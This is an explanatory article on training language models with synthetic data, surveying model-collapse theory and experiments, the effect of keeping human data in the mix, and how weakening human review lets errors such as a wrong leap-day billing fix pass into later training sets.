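# Training AI on the output of earlier AI when human reviewers are losing skill

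## How models learn from earlier models, and where people check the output

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of examples. People wrote almost all of the examples used for early models. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is training data that a model produced, such as rewritten web pages, worked answers, computer code, and judgments of other models' answers. A generation is one round of training in which a model learns partly from the previous model's output. People still take part in every generation, but what they contribute varies greatly between stages of training.

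### The stages of training

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' published reports and found that most model families go through pretraining, then fine-tuning, then updates.

In pretraining the model works through a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts the collection at more than 32 trillion tokens. Training pushes down the quantity

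$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gave to it. A low value means that the model gave high probability to the text as it stands. The formula has no term for truth and none for authorship. A false sentence counts exactly as much as a true one, and a machine's sentence as much as a person's.

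Synthetic text enters training as early as pretraining. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call it "a standard component" of training, and they generated over a trillion tokens just to compare ways of rephrasing web pages. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model's training data: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of that went into the mix, about two fifths of the mix was synthetic. Most of this synthetic text is derived from human writing. A model takes a web page that the curators selected for quality and rewrites it, for example as questions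 and answers, so the facts mostly come from a person, while the wording and the choice of what to keep come from the model.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers fine-tune it to answer them. They collect prompts with the answers they want and train on these pairs with the same formula as in pretraining, except that the prediction now also depends on the prompt. People can write the answers, but *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that human annotation is costly or slow, which is why synthetic data are well established in the stages after pretraining.

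Distillation is training one model on the output of another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a stronger teacher model supplies examples and a smaller student model learns to imitate it. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a simple method that keeps the prompts of an existing data set, replaces its answers with the teacher's, and trains the student on those answers as if they were correct. DeepSeek used a more complex method. It trained more than ten specialist models, had a single student write its own answers, and trained the student to bring its probabilities at each token closer to those of the specialists.

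For many requests there is no single right answer, and people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Workers see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score $r$ such that the scores reproduce the workers' choices, usually through

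$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A 2-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) calls this process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step. People judge only the sample of answers used to train the reward model, which then judges the rest in their place and repeats their mistakes.

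In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model also chooses the preferred answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of Zephyr, a small model that learned from answers that strong teacher models had written and ranked. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training without a separate reward model, in which the network that writes the answers also scores them against rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The developer's own assessment is that this makes the scoring very robust.

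A program can check some answers without a judge, by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against its tests, and training can reward the answers that pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Compilers, proof checkers and laboratory experiments provide checks that do not depend on the model being trained. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases where a task allows it, and reserves self-scoring for tasks that are hard to verify.

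When developers update a model, according to Vu and colleagues, they reuse old training data and add newly scraped web text, some of it generated by their own models or a competitor's. They collect this synthetic data without seeking it out. DeepSeek tries to keep mass-produced pages out of its web data, citing the risk of model collapse. This is consistent with its use of ten or so teacher models, which it chose deliberately.

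The largest American developers also train on synthetic data, but they give few details, and for most leading models the amount is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, adds that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It puts the whole text collection at more than 10 trillion tokens but gives no figure for the synthetic part. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of that summary, finds that Anthropic describes its training data only at a high level.

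### Where human information comes in

Across all these stages, what people know reaches a model in four ways.

1. People write text. This covers web pages and books, and also the conversations of users who allow a developer to train on them.
2. People label or rank output. Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection", and a user who presses a thumbs-down button does a little of the same work for free.
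3. People select output by publishing it, merging it into a program or voting it up. Few of them think of this as labelling training data, but it works as labelling once somebody collects the results.
4. People build the tests that output must pass: the answer key to a set of mathematics problems, the checks that come with a piece of software.

These kinds of human input differ greatly in how much information they carry. A choice between two answers, or a decision to accept or reject one, conveys at most one bit. A ranking of four answers conveys at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. A page of original prose conveys a couple of thousand bits, on the common estimate of one bit per letter. When a developer replaces human writing with model writing that a person has approved, the person contributes almost none of the content, and the quality of the result then depends on whether the approval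 was right. A test is different because someone can write it once and then use it to check millions of answers.

### One code fix, followed from model to model

Many software projects keep their code in repositories on GitHub. To change the code, someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, and a maintainer either merges it into the code or rejects it. Coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands, now open large numbers of pull requests.

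Suppose a shop's billing program crashes for customers who signed up on 29 February. Under the shop's terms, their next renewal is due on 28 February. An agent writes a fix that stops the crash but sets the renewal to 1 March, a day late.

The agent could catch the error by running the program and comparing the date with the terms. If it doesn't, the project's tests could catch it if somebody wrote one for the date. If the only relevant test checks that the program no longer crashes, the fix passes despite the error.

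The next check is the reviewer, the person or model that accepts, rejects or corrects output before it goes further. The chance that a reviewer accepts a wrong output is the false acceptance rate, which is 100% for a maintainer who merges without looking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories. It found that 84.0% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, while 15.9% showed some human participation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a lower figure, 61.4%, for requests without a record of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sampled 11,048 closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars and excluded only 1,249 for having no human comment. These studies select different requests and count different traces, and a maintainer can read code closely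 without leaving a comment, so none of these numbers gives the share that a person checked. Still, 4,274 requests in the last sample, nearly four in ten, were rejected.

If the maintainer merges the fix, a customer may complain about the date, and a second pull request may correct it. That correction helps the customer but doesn't necessarily help the next model, because the first pull request stays in the project's history with the status "merged". *Who Finishes the Job?* studies how often agents' merged work needs this kind of follow-up.

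That status matters to whoever builds the next training set. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes how its developers collected merged pull requests from hundreds of thousands of repositories, matched them with the bug reports they answered, and made over 2 million training samples. The merge serves as a "natural correctness supervision signal". The developers also removed auto-generated artifacts, inessential dependency changes and repeated patterns. That filter probably would not catch a whole pull request written by an agent, since the term auto-generated artifacts more naturally refers to machine-made files. If it does not, a model could be trained to treat the date of 1 March as correct because a maintainer merged it.

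Other pipelines apply stricter checks. A separate pipeline in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* keeps a fix only if every test that failed before now passes and every test that passed before still does. It yielded 30,000 samples, compared with the 2 million that relied on merge status. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) run each project's full tests before and after the fix, repeat the run three times to remove unstable results, and have three models judge whether the task description is clear enough. This produces 32,079 tasks, which no person checks individually.

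The leap-day fix passes all of these checks. The crash test failed before the fix and passes now, and nothing else broke. *SWE-Next* (2026), which builds its tasks in a similar way, calls the merged change the "ground-truth patch", but such a patch is strictly a training signal, meaning anything used during training to indicate which outputs are right. Ground truth is the fact or considered human judgement that the signal is supposed to reflect. Here the ground truth is 28 February, which the leap-day fix gets wrong.

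The problem is worse when the agent writes the test as well as the fix. Badertdinov and colleagues select pull requests that add or change tests, because those tests later determine the reward. Suppose an agent wrote one of these tests, and it passes only if the code returns 1 March, when the correct answer is 28 February. A later model that answers correctly then fails. The test still runs automatically and looks like an outside check, but it enforces an earlier model's mistake.

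### Three losses that people run together

The leap-day error is one kind of loss. There are two others, and each of the three can happen without the rest.

Rare content, which statisticians call the tail of a distribution, can disappear from a model's output. A large collection of human code may hold a few dozen programs that handle the Ethiopian calendar, but a collection sampled from a model that learned from it may hold none, even if every program in it is correct. Thinning tails are one part of model collapse, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define as a decline in performance as successive generations of models train on more and more synthetic data. They distinguish this from a single round of distillation, where the student model may inherit the teacher's traits, good or bad, without that decline.

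Labels can become less accurate even while the collection stays as varied as ever. Measuring this means comparing the labels with the ground truth, which requires a person or system able to establish it. Counting the different kinds of program left in the collection would not reveal the decline.

Reviewers can lose skill, and the way to measure this is to give them a task without AI. The form of loss that matters most here is deskilling, a decline in what a person can do unaided because they rely on automation. A maintainer could lose the ability to spot a wrong date while the training data stay clean, because good tests catch the errors the maintainer misses. Conversely, a maintainer who has lost no skill but has two hundred pull requests waiting could merge a bad one without reading it.

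Models that learn from the output of earlier models depend on people to catch the earlier models' errors and supply what they left out. If those people are losing the skill to do this because they too rely on models, errors and omissions may pass from each generation of models to the next with less and less correction.

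## Model collapse: what is lost when models train on model output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which model-generated data pollute the training set of the next generation, which then learns a false picture of the original data. In what the paper calls early model collapse, a model loses information about the rare items in the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much less variance (spread around the average).

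They trace the process to three kinds of error, which can add up from one generation to the next.

- Statistical error arises because a training set is a finite sample, and a finite sample can miss things. With unlimited samples it would disappear.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. If the data form two separate humps and the model can draw only one, it will put a good deal of probability in the gap between them, however much data it gets. On its own this error occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single hump perfectly.
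- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of objective. It remains even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a theoretical study of a common type of image generator, divides the error differently, into four sources. One of them, truncation (cutting a calculation short), is enough to cause a progressive drift away from the real data.

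### A rare word and a bell curve

Statistical error is enough to cause collapse even when everything else works perfectly. Take a model that is just a table of word frequencies. To train it, we count the words in a data set, and to generate text, we draw words at random with those frequencies. Suppose that a certain word has probability 1/1000 and that each generation draws 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the first draw is

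$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the word is missing from a sample, the next table gives it a frequency of zero, and no later sample can contain it. If it appears, whether once, twice or four times, the next draw starts from that count. The count keeps changing at random until the word either disappears, with probability 999/1000, or displaces every other word, with probability 1/1000.

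Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a word occurred $c$ times in the original data, the chance that it is still present after $k$ generations is at least

$$1-e^{-c/k}$$

Suppose a collection of code contains 30 programs that handle the Ethiopian calendar, and treat each program as one draw. Under the formula, the chance that any are left is above 99% after five generations, but after a hundred it can only be shown to be at least 26%. An item that occurred once has about an 84% chance of being gone within ten generations.

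The formula uses the number of times a word occurs and does not include the size of the collection. A word lasts longer if it occurs more times in a larger collection. But a larger collection also adds new words that occur only once, and those disappear as fast as words that occur once in a small collection. Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop with simple models of word sequences, generating a million tokens per generation, and their bounds matched the number of distinct words that survived.

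The other standard example is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ values from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. Then draw $n$ values from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the fitted variance is on average slightly too small:

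$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations about 37% is left.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few runs with large rises keep the average constant. Without the correction, most runs also fall below the average. After 100 generations, the average variance is 37% of its starting value, but the median is only about 13%.

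For the corrected version, Suresh and colleagues proved that

$$P(\sigma_k>\epsilon)\le\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and $\epsilon$ is any threshold. With $n=100$, the bound implies a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 generations. This is an upper limit on the time, and the actual fall is faster. The limit grows in proportion to $n$, so with large data sets collapse of this kind could be very slow.

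That reassurance holds only if each generation draws faithfully from its model, but developers often choose settings that favour typical output because it looks better. Xie and Hu point out that a low temperature (a setting that makes probable tokens more probable still) removes rare events from the generated text that becomes the next training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) represents this in the bell-curve example by drawing from a curve with variance $\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is below 1. At $\lambda=0.9$, the expected variance falls to 35% of its original value in ten generations, and larger samples do not slow this down.

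### The experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured its performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered the model's perplexity on that dataset from 115 to 34.

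They then gave the fine-tuned model every 64-token block of the training text and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued to the ninth generation and repeated the whole experiment five times. In one variant, the later models trained on no original text and lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. In the other, each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, and the loss was minor. The second variant also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human text.

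The first model also scored the text that its successors wrote. Over the generations, it assigned a high probability to more of that text, but a long tail of sequences also appeared that it would never have produced. The models were losing the rare content of the human text and adding errors of their own. In one printed example, the prompt is about the builders of medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation is a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

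Repetition of this kind is a known weakness of text generators, so Shumailov and colleagues repeated the test with a penalty on repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse. The models generated text by beam search, which follows the five most promising continuations at each step and so favours probable text. Some of the narrowing may come from beam search rather than from finite samples.

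Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models from scratch in every generation. They used StyleGAN2 for photographs of faces. For handwritten digits, they used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. They measured quality as precision, which is roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real data. They measured variety as recall, which is the share of the real data's variety that the generated images cover.

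When each generation learned only from faithful samples of earlier models' output, precision and recall both fell. A cross-hatched pattern, faint at first, spread over the faces, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the samples favoured typical images, precision rose, but recall fell faster than before. The digits stayed legible, but the handwriting became less varied until the model was in effect producing one version of each digit. Any check that looks at outputs one at a time, as most human review does, would have missed this loss of variety.

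Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline but did not stop it within the generations tested. Adding enough new real images in each generation could prevent it.

### What later work changed

Shumailov and colleagues called the process inevitable and universal among generative models. Their proofs still hold for the loop they analysed, in which each generation's data replace the last and no outside data are added. Later researchers narrowed the claim by changing those conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises their findings that stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data stays in the mix, and how the training set grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another. In its example, one model trains only on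 another model's output and does not collapse, because that other model draws only on stable sources. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for the bell curve, any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, although a small share makes convergence slow.

The estimated time scale has also changed. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) accepted the assumptions of the word-frequency model and calculated how many generations pass before only one item is left. The number grows in proportion to the size of the data set multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. They concluded that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. They note that total collapse is only the most extreme outcome. Rare content can disappear far sooner. By the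 formula of Suresh and colleagues, most words that occur once are gone within ten generations.

Models trained on model output can avoid a runaway decline and still lose quality. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigation, where quality levels off below that of the first model, from prevention, where later models are at least as good as the first. According to the paper, research had not yet found a way to achieve prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge. In language models, the loss may also be hard to see. *SynthSentry* (2026), which covers ways to detect synthetic text in training data, describes earlier experiments in which factual accuracy fell while the text stayed fluent.

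Reviewers of this literature still reach opposite conclusions. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Schaeffer and colleagues think that several of the best-known collapse scenarios are easy to avoid. The disagreement is partly about which experiments resemble real training and partly about what "collapse" means.

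### Eight definitions of the same term

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, sometimes several in the same paper. They applied all eight to a simple loop in which a model fits a straight line to data points. The model then produces new values by adding random noise of a fixed size to its line, and the next model learns only from those values. The table shows whether this loop counts as collapse under each definition.

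| Definition of model collapse | Does the straight-line loop collapse? |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Yes |
| Error on real data rises at all | Yes |
| Error on real data grows without limit | Yes |
| The variety of the output shrinks towards zero | No |
| The usual relation between amount of data and performance changes | Yes |
| Distinct kinds of real data disappear or blur together | No |
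| Rare real data disappear | No |
| Output appears that the real data would not contain | No |

The line drifts further and further from the truth, without limit, but the values stay as spread out as ever because each generation adds fresh noise of the same size.

Researchers have also disagreed in print about what counts as collapse. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, where synthetic faces accumulated alongside the real ones, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because performance had got worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the decline had stopped. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the two groups were using different definitions. In the version of the OPT-125M result that Schaeffer and colleagues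 examined, perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. They think this is collapse if the word means the appearance of invented data, but not if it means unlimited error or the loss of rare data.

Even for a bell curve, whether the loop collapses, in the sense of unlimited error, depends on the divisor used to estimate the variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the original curve and its successors grows without limit while the variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the distance grows because the mean wanders, not because the variance vanishes. The proof of unlimited growth uses the corrected estimate of variance, which divides by $n-1$ and keeps the expected size of the mean's steps constant. With division by $n$, the expected steps shrink and the expected squared distance levels off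 at $2\sigma_0^2$, although the tails still vanish.

Papers also disagree about whether to judge collapse by averages over many training runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages give little guidance because a developer trains one sequence of models, not thousands in parallel. It proposes defining collapse as a single run almost certainly ending up at least some fixed distance from the truth. *Context Collapse* (2026) also favours results about single runs. The bell curve example supports this preference, since the corrected estimate preserves the average variance across runs while each run loses its variance.

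*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. The definitions most relevant to whether human knowledge survives in models are the disappearance of rare data and the appearance of invented data. An average error can hide both. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the catastrophic scenarios but expect rare data to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. Their forecast is a judgement that gives more weight to more realistic studies, and several of them also worked on the research that found that accumulating data protects against collapse.

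### Mode collapse, overfitting and catastrophic forgetting

Mode collapse is an older term for a fault that can appear in a single round of training on purely human data. It is best known from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network may learn to produce only a few kinds of image that the second classifies as real, such as convincing sevens but no fours. Model collapse can end in the same loss of variety, which one of the eight definitions covers. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking the first model in the series, which was trained on human data. If that model already draws no fours, the fault did not come from training on model output.

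Overfitting means that a single model has learned accidental details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers detect it by comparing the model's performance on training data with its performance on real data that they held back. Overfitting can make model collapse worse, because an overfitted model may assign high probability to things that the data never contained, and the next generation then learns from samples of them. But collapse can also happen without overfitting. A bell curve with two parameters can barely overfit a hundred points, yet its variance still disappears over the generations as each new curve is fitted to samples from the previous one.

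Model collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns one task after another and the new training overwrites what it learned before. A model trained on contracts and then on medical notes may get worse at contracts, even if people wrote every word of both. One remedy is to mix earlier examples back into the training. Xie and Hu attribute forgetting to interference between tasks, and model collapse to models learning repeatedly from generated data. The image experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues separate the two, because they started every generation with an untrained network, which had no earlier learning to overwrite.

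## What happens when human data are kept in the mix

The proofs that model collapse is inevitable assume replacement, where each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Real developers rarely work like that. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the first version of Meta's Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, presumably with both human and machine text accumulating. They therefore studied accumulation, where developers keep the original data and add each later batch.

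### Why accumulation limits the error

The argument uses linear regression. Suppose a number $y$ depends on $d$ measured features through fixed weights $w^*$, plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. It then produces new values of $y$ for the same inputs, with noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. A model's error is the average squared gap between its predictions and the true relation.

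Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already solved the case of replacement. Each generation makes a new estimation error and adds it to the errors it inherited, so after $n$ generations

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Under accumulation, model $n$ learns from $n$ batches of equal size. Because the inputs are the same in every batch, its weights are simply the average of the weights that each batch would give by itself. The newest batch agrees with the previous model except for an error $e_n$ that comes from its own noise, which gives

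$$\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

The noise in the tenth batch therefore moves the weights only a tenth as far as it would under replacement. Since the error is a square, the tenth batch adds a hundredth as much to it. Summing over the generations gives the formula that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

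With 10 weights, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 under replacement and about 0.155 under accumulation. Under accumulation it can never exceed 0.165, even though the share of real data in the training set falls to 10% in the tenth generation and 1% in the hundredth.

Some of this protection comes just from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which each generation discards the old data but draws a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The terms of the sum are then $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and the error grows without limit, though very slowly. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

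| Regime | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Replacement with ever larger synthetic sets | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Experiments with neural networks mostly match the algebra. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. In the halfway case, the models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" text was machine-generated. The comparison between regimes is still valid, but stories with a kindergarten vocabulary are a poor test of whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

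Image models trained on photographs of faces did less well. Their error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but rarer ones such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### Why a little synthetic data can stop progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear regression but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that larger training sets can stop improving a model when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic.

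They analysed a single round of training on mixed data. A share $s$ of the examples has synthetic labels, which come from weights that differ from the true ones by some fixed amount $\delta$. As the training set grows with $s$ unchanged, the noise averages out and least squares settles on a compromise between the two sets of weights:

$$(1-s)\,w^*+s\,(w^*+\delta)=w^*+s\,\delta$$

In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features of equal variance, the error that remains is $s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. At 1% synthetic data, this floor is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch, which is negligible for a small data set. For example, with 10 weights, a noise variance of 1 and a squared mismatch of 1, the ordinary error at 1,000 examples is about 0.01, a hundred times the floor. At 100,000 examples the two are equal, and adding more data can at most halve the total error. If 10% of the data is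 synthetic, the two are equal at 1,000 examples. The floor therefore matters most to developers with very large collections, who count on more data to improve results.

Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with the language model GPT-2. They also found that poor synthetic data generally harm bigger models more, until the model has about as many adjustable parameters as there are training examples. Beyond that point, a bigger model may be harmed less, but the floor does not go away entirely.

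Both results can be true because they assume different faults in the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the previous model errs only because it learned from a finite sample, so its labels would be closer to the truth if every generation had ten times as many examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that $\delta$ stays the same however much data there is, so a larger sample only reproduces it more exactly. The two papers also define collapse differently. A model whose error stays at the floor forever has not collapsed in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, because its error is bounded, but it has collapsed in Dohmatob and colleagues' sense, because it no longer gains from more data.

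For language models, a fixed mismatch is probably the more realistic assumption. Model text differs from human text partly because developers sample it at low temperature and train models towards a preferred style, and a bigger sample cures neither. Accumulation gives weaker protection here too. If every synthetic batch carries the same systematic error $b$ on top of its noise, the update above becomes $\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+(b+e_n)/n$, and the weights drift by

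$$b\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

Errors that point the same way every time add up to about $1.9b$ after ten generations and $4.2b$ after a hundred, with no upper limit. The bound of $\pi^2/6$ does not apply to them because it is for random errors, which partly cancel.

### How much real data a loop needs

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop in which every generation trains on the same real data set plus a synthetic set $\lambda$ times as large, drawn from the latest model. They proved that the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and

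$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{a}\right)<\frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, and the constants $L$ and $a$ describe how smooth and how sharply peaked the fitting problem is. If the type of model can represent the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the condition is that there is less than half as much synthetic data as real data, which means that less than a third of the mix is synthetic. Each round of retraining then shrinks a small deviation to at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ of its size, which is a third when $\lambda$ is a quarter.

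The condition guarantees stability, but loops that don't meet it may also be stable. In tests with one kind of image generator, retraining on small pictures of faces was stable only for $\lambda$ below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same kind of generator stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic images ($\lambda = 1$). Xie and Hu also conclude that the safe share depends on the task. If about two fifths of the training mix for the Trinity model was synthetic, $\lambda$ was about 0.7, outside the guarantee. That doesn't mean the model is unstable, especially since most of the synthetic text was rephrased human writing rather than freely generated text.

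Alemohammad and colleagues found that image models kept declining when trained with a fixed set of real photographs, and needed new ones. Bertrand and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that old real data can be enough if they make up a high share of the training data. But their theorem only guarantees a return to the best model of the chosen type. If that model leaves out something people know, every later model will leave it out too.

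Under pure accumulation, the training set grows with each generation, and so does the cost of computing. Developers can instead keep all the data but train each generation on a sample of fixed size. Vu and colleagues consider this the closest match to practice, judging by what developers disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two other ways of using data. With samples of fixed size, they observed "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" in performance across generations.

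Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked how far the benefit of accumulation extends beyond linear regression. They looked at maximum likelihood in general, with $n$ new synthetic examples in every generation and only the first batch real. Under standard smoothness conditions, the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones stays, with high probability, below

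$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\delta$ is now the accepted chance of failure, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The number of generations does not appear in the bound. It enters only through a requirement that $n$ be large enough, and that requirement grows very slowly, like a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

They then showed that the conditions matter. For any sample size, they constructed a family of distributions in which the first model is excellent and the second is bad with a probability that does not shrink as the sample size grows. Maximum likelihood works well on real data in these families, and the original data are still in the training set when the second model fails. Keeping the human data therefore does not guarantee that later models will be good. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks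 mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. That is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify $C$ for a large language model, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the bound is tight enough to be useful.

Accumulation can also fail before a model starts to learn. Statisticians with thousands of candidate variables often select the most promising ones first and fit a model to those. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* examines this with a data set of 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. When each generation's labels come from the previous model, the selection can drop variables that real labels would have kept, and later fits cannot use them. Accumulating data helps if the pooled labels still rank the right variables highest, but once the ranking has reversed, more data of the same kind only make the wrong selection more certain.

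### Adding new human data in every generation

People keep writing, so new human data arrive alongside the new synthetic data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, call this contaminated recursive training. In each round, a share $\alpha$ of the new batch is real and the rest comes from the latest model. Each batch goes into one growing pool, with no attempt to separate real data from synthetic, and the next model trains on the whole pool.

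Suppose that with purely real data the model's error would fall in proportion to $N^{-r}$ for $N$ examples. Wang and colleagues proved that in the contaminated loop, after $t$ rounds, the error is at most of the order of

$$t^{-\min(r,\,\alpha)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $r$ and $\alpha$ are equal. The share of real data enters the exponent for a fairly simple reason. In round $t$ the new batch makes up about $1/t$ of the pool, and a share $\alpha$ of that batch is free of inherited error. The pool's inherited error therefore falls by a fraction of about $\alpha/t$ per round, and over many rounds this adds up to a decline like $t^{-\alpha}$.

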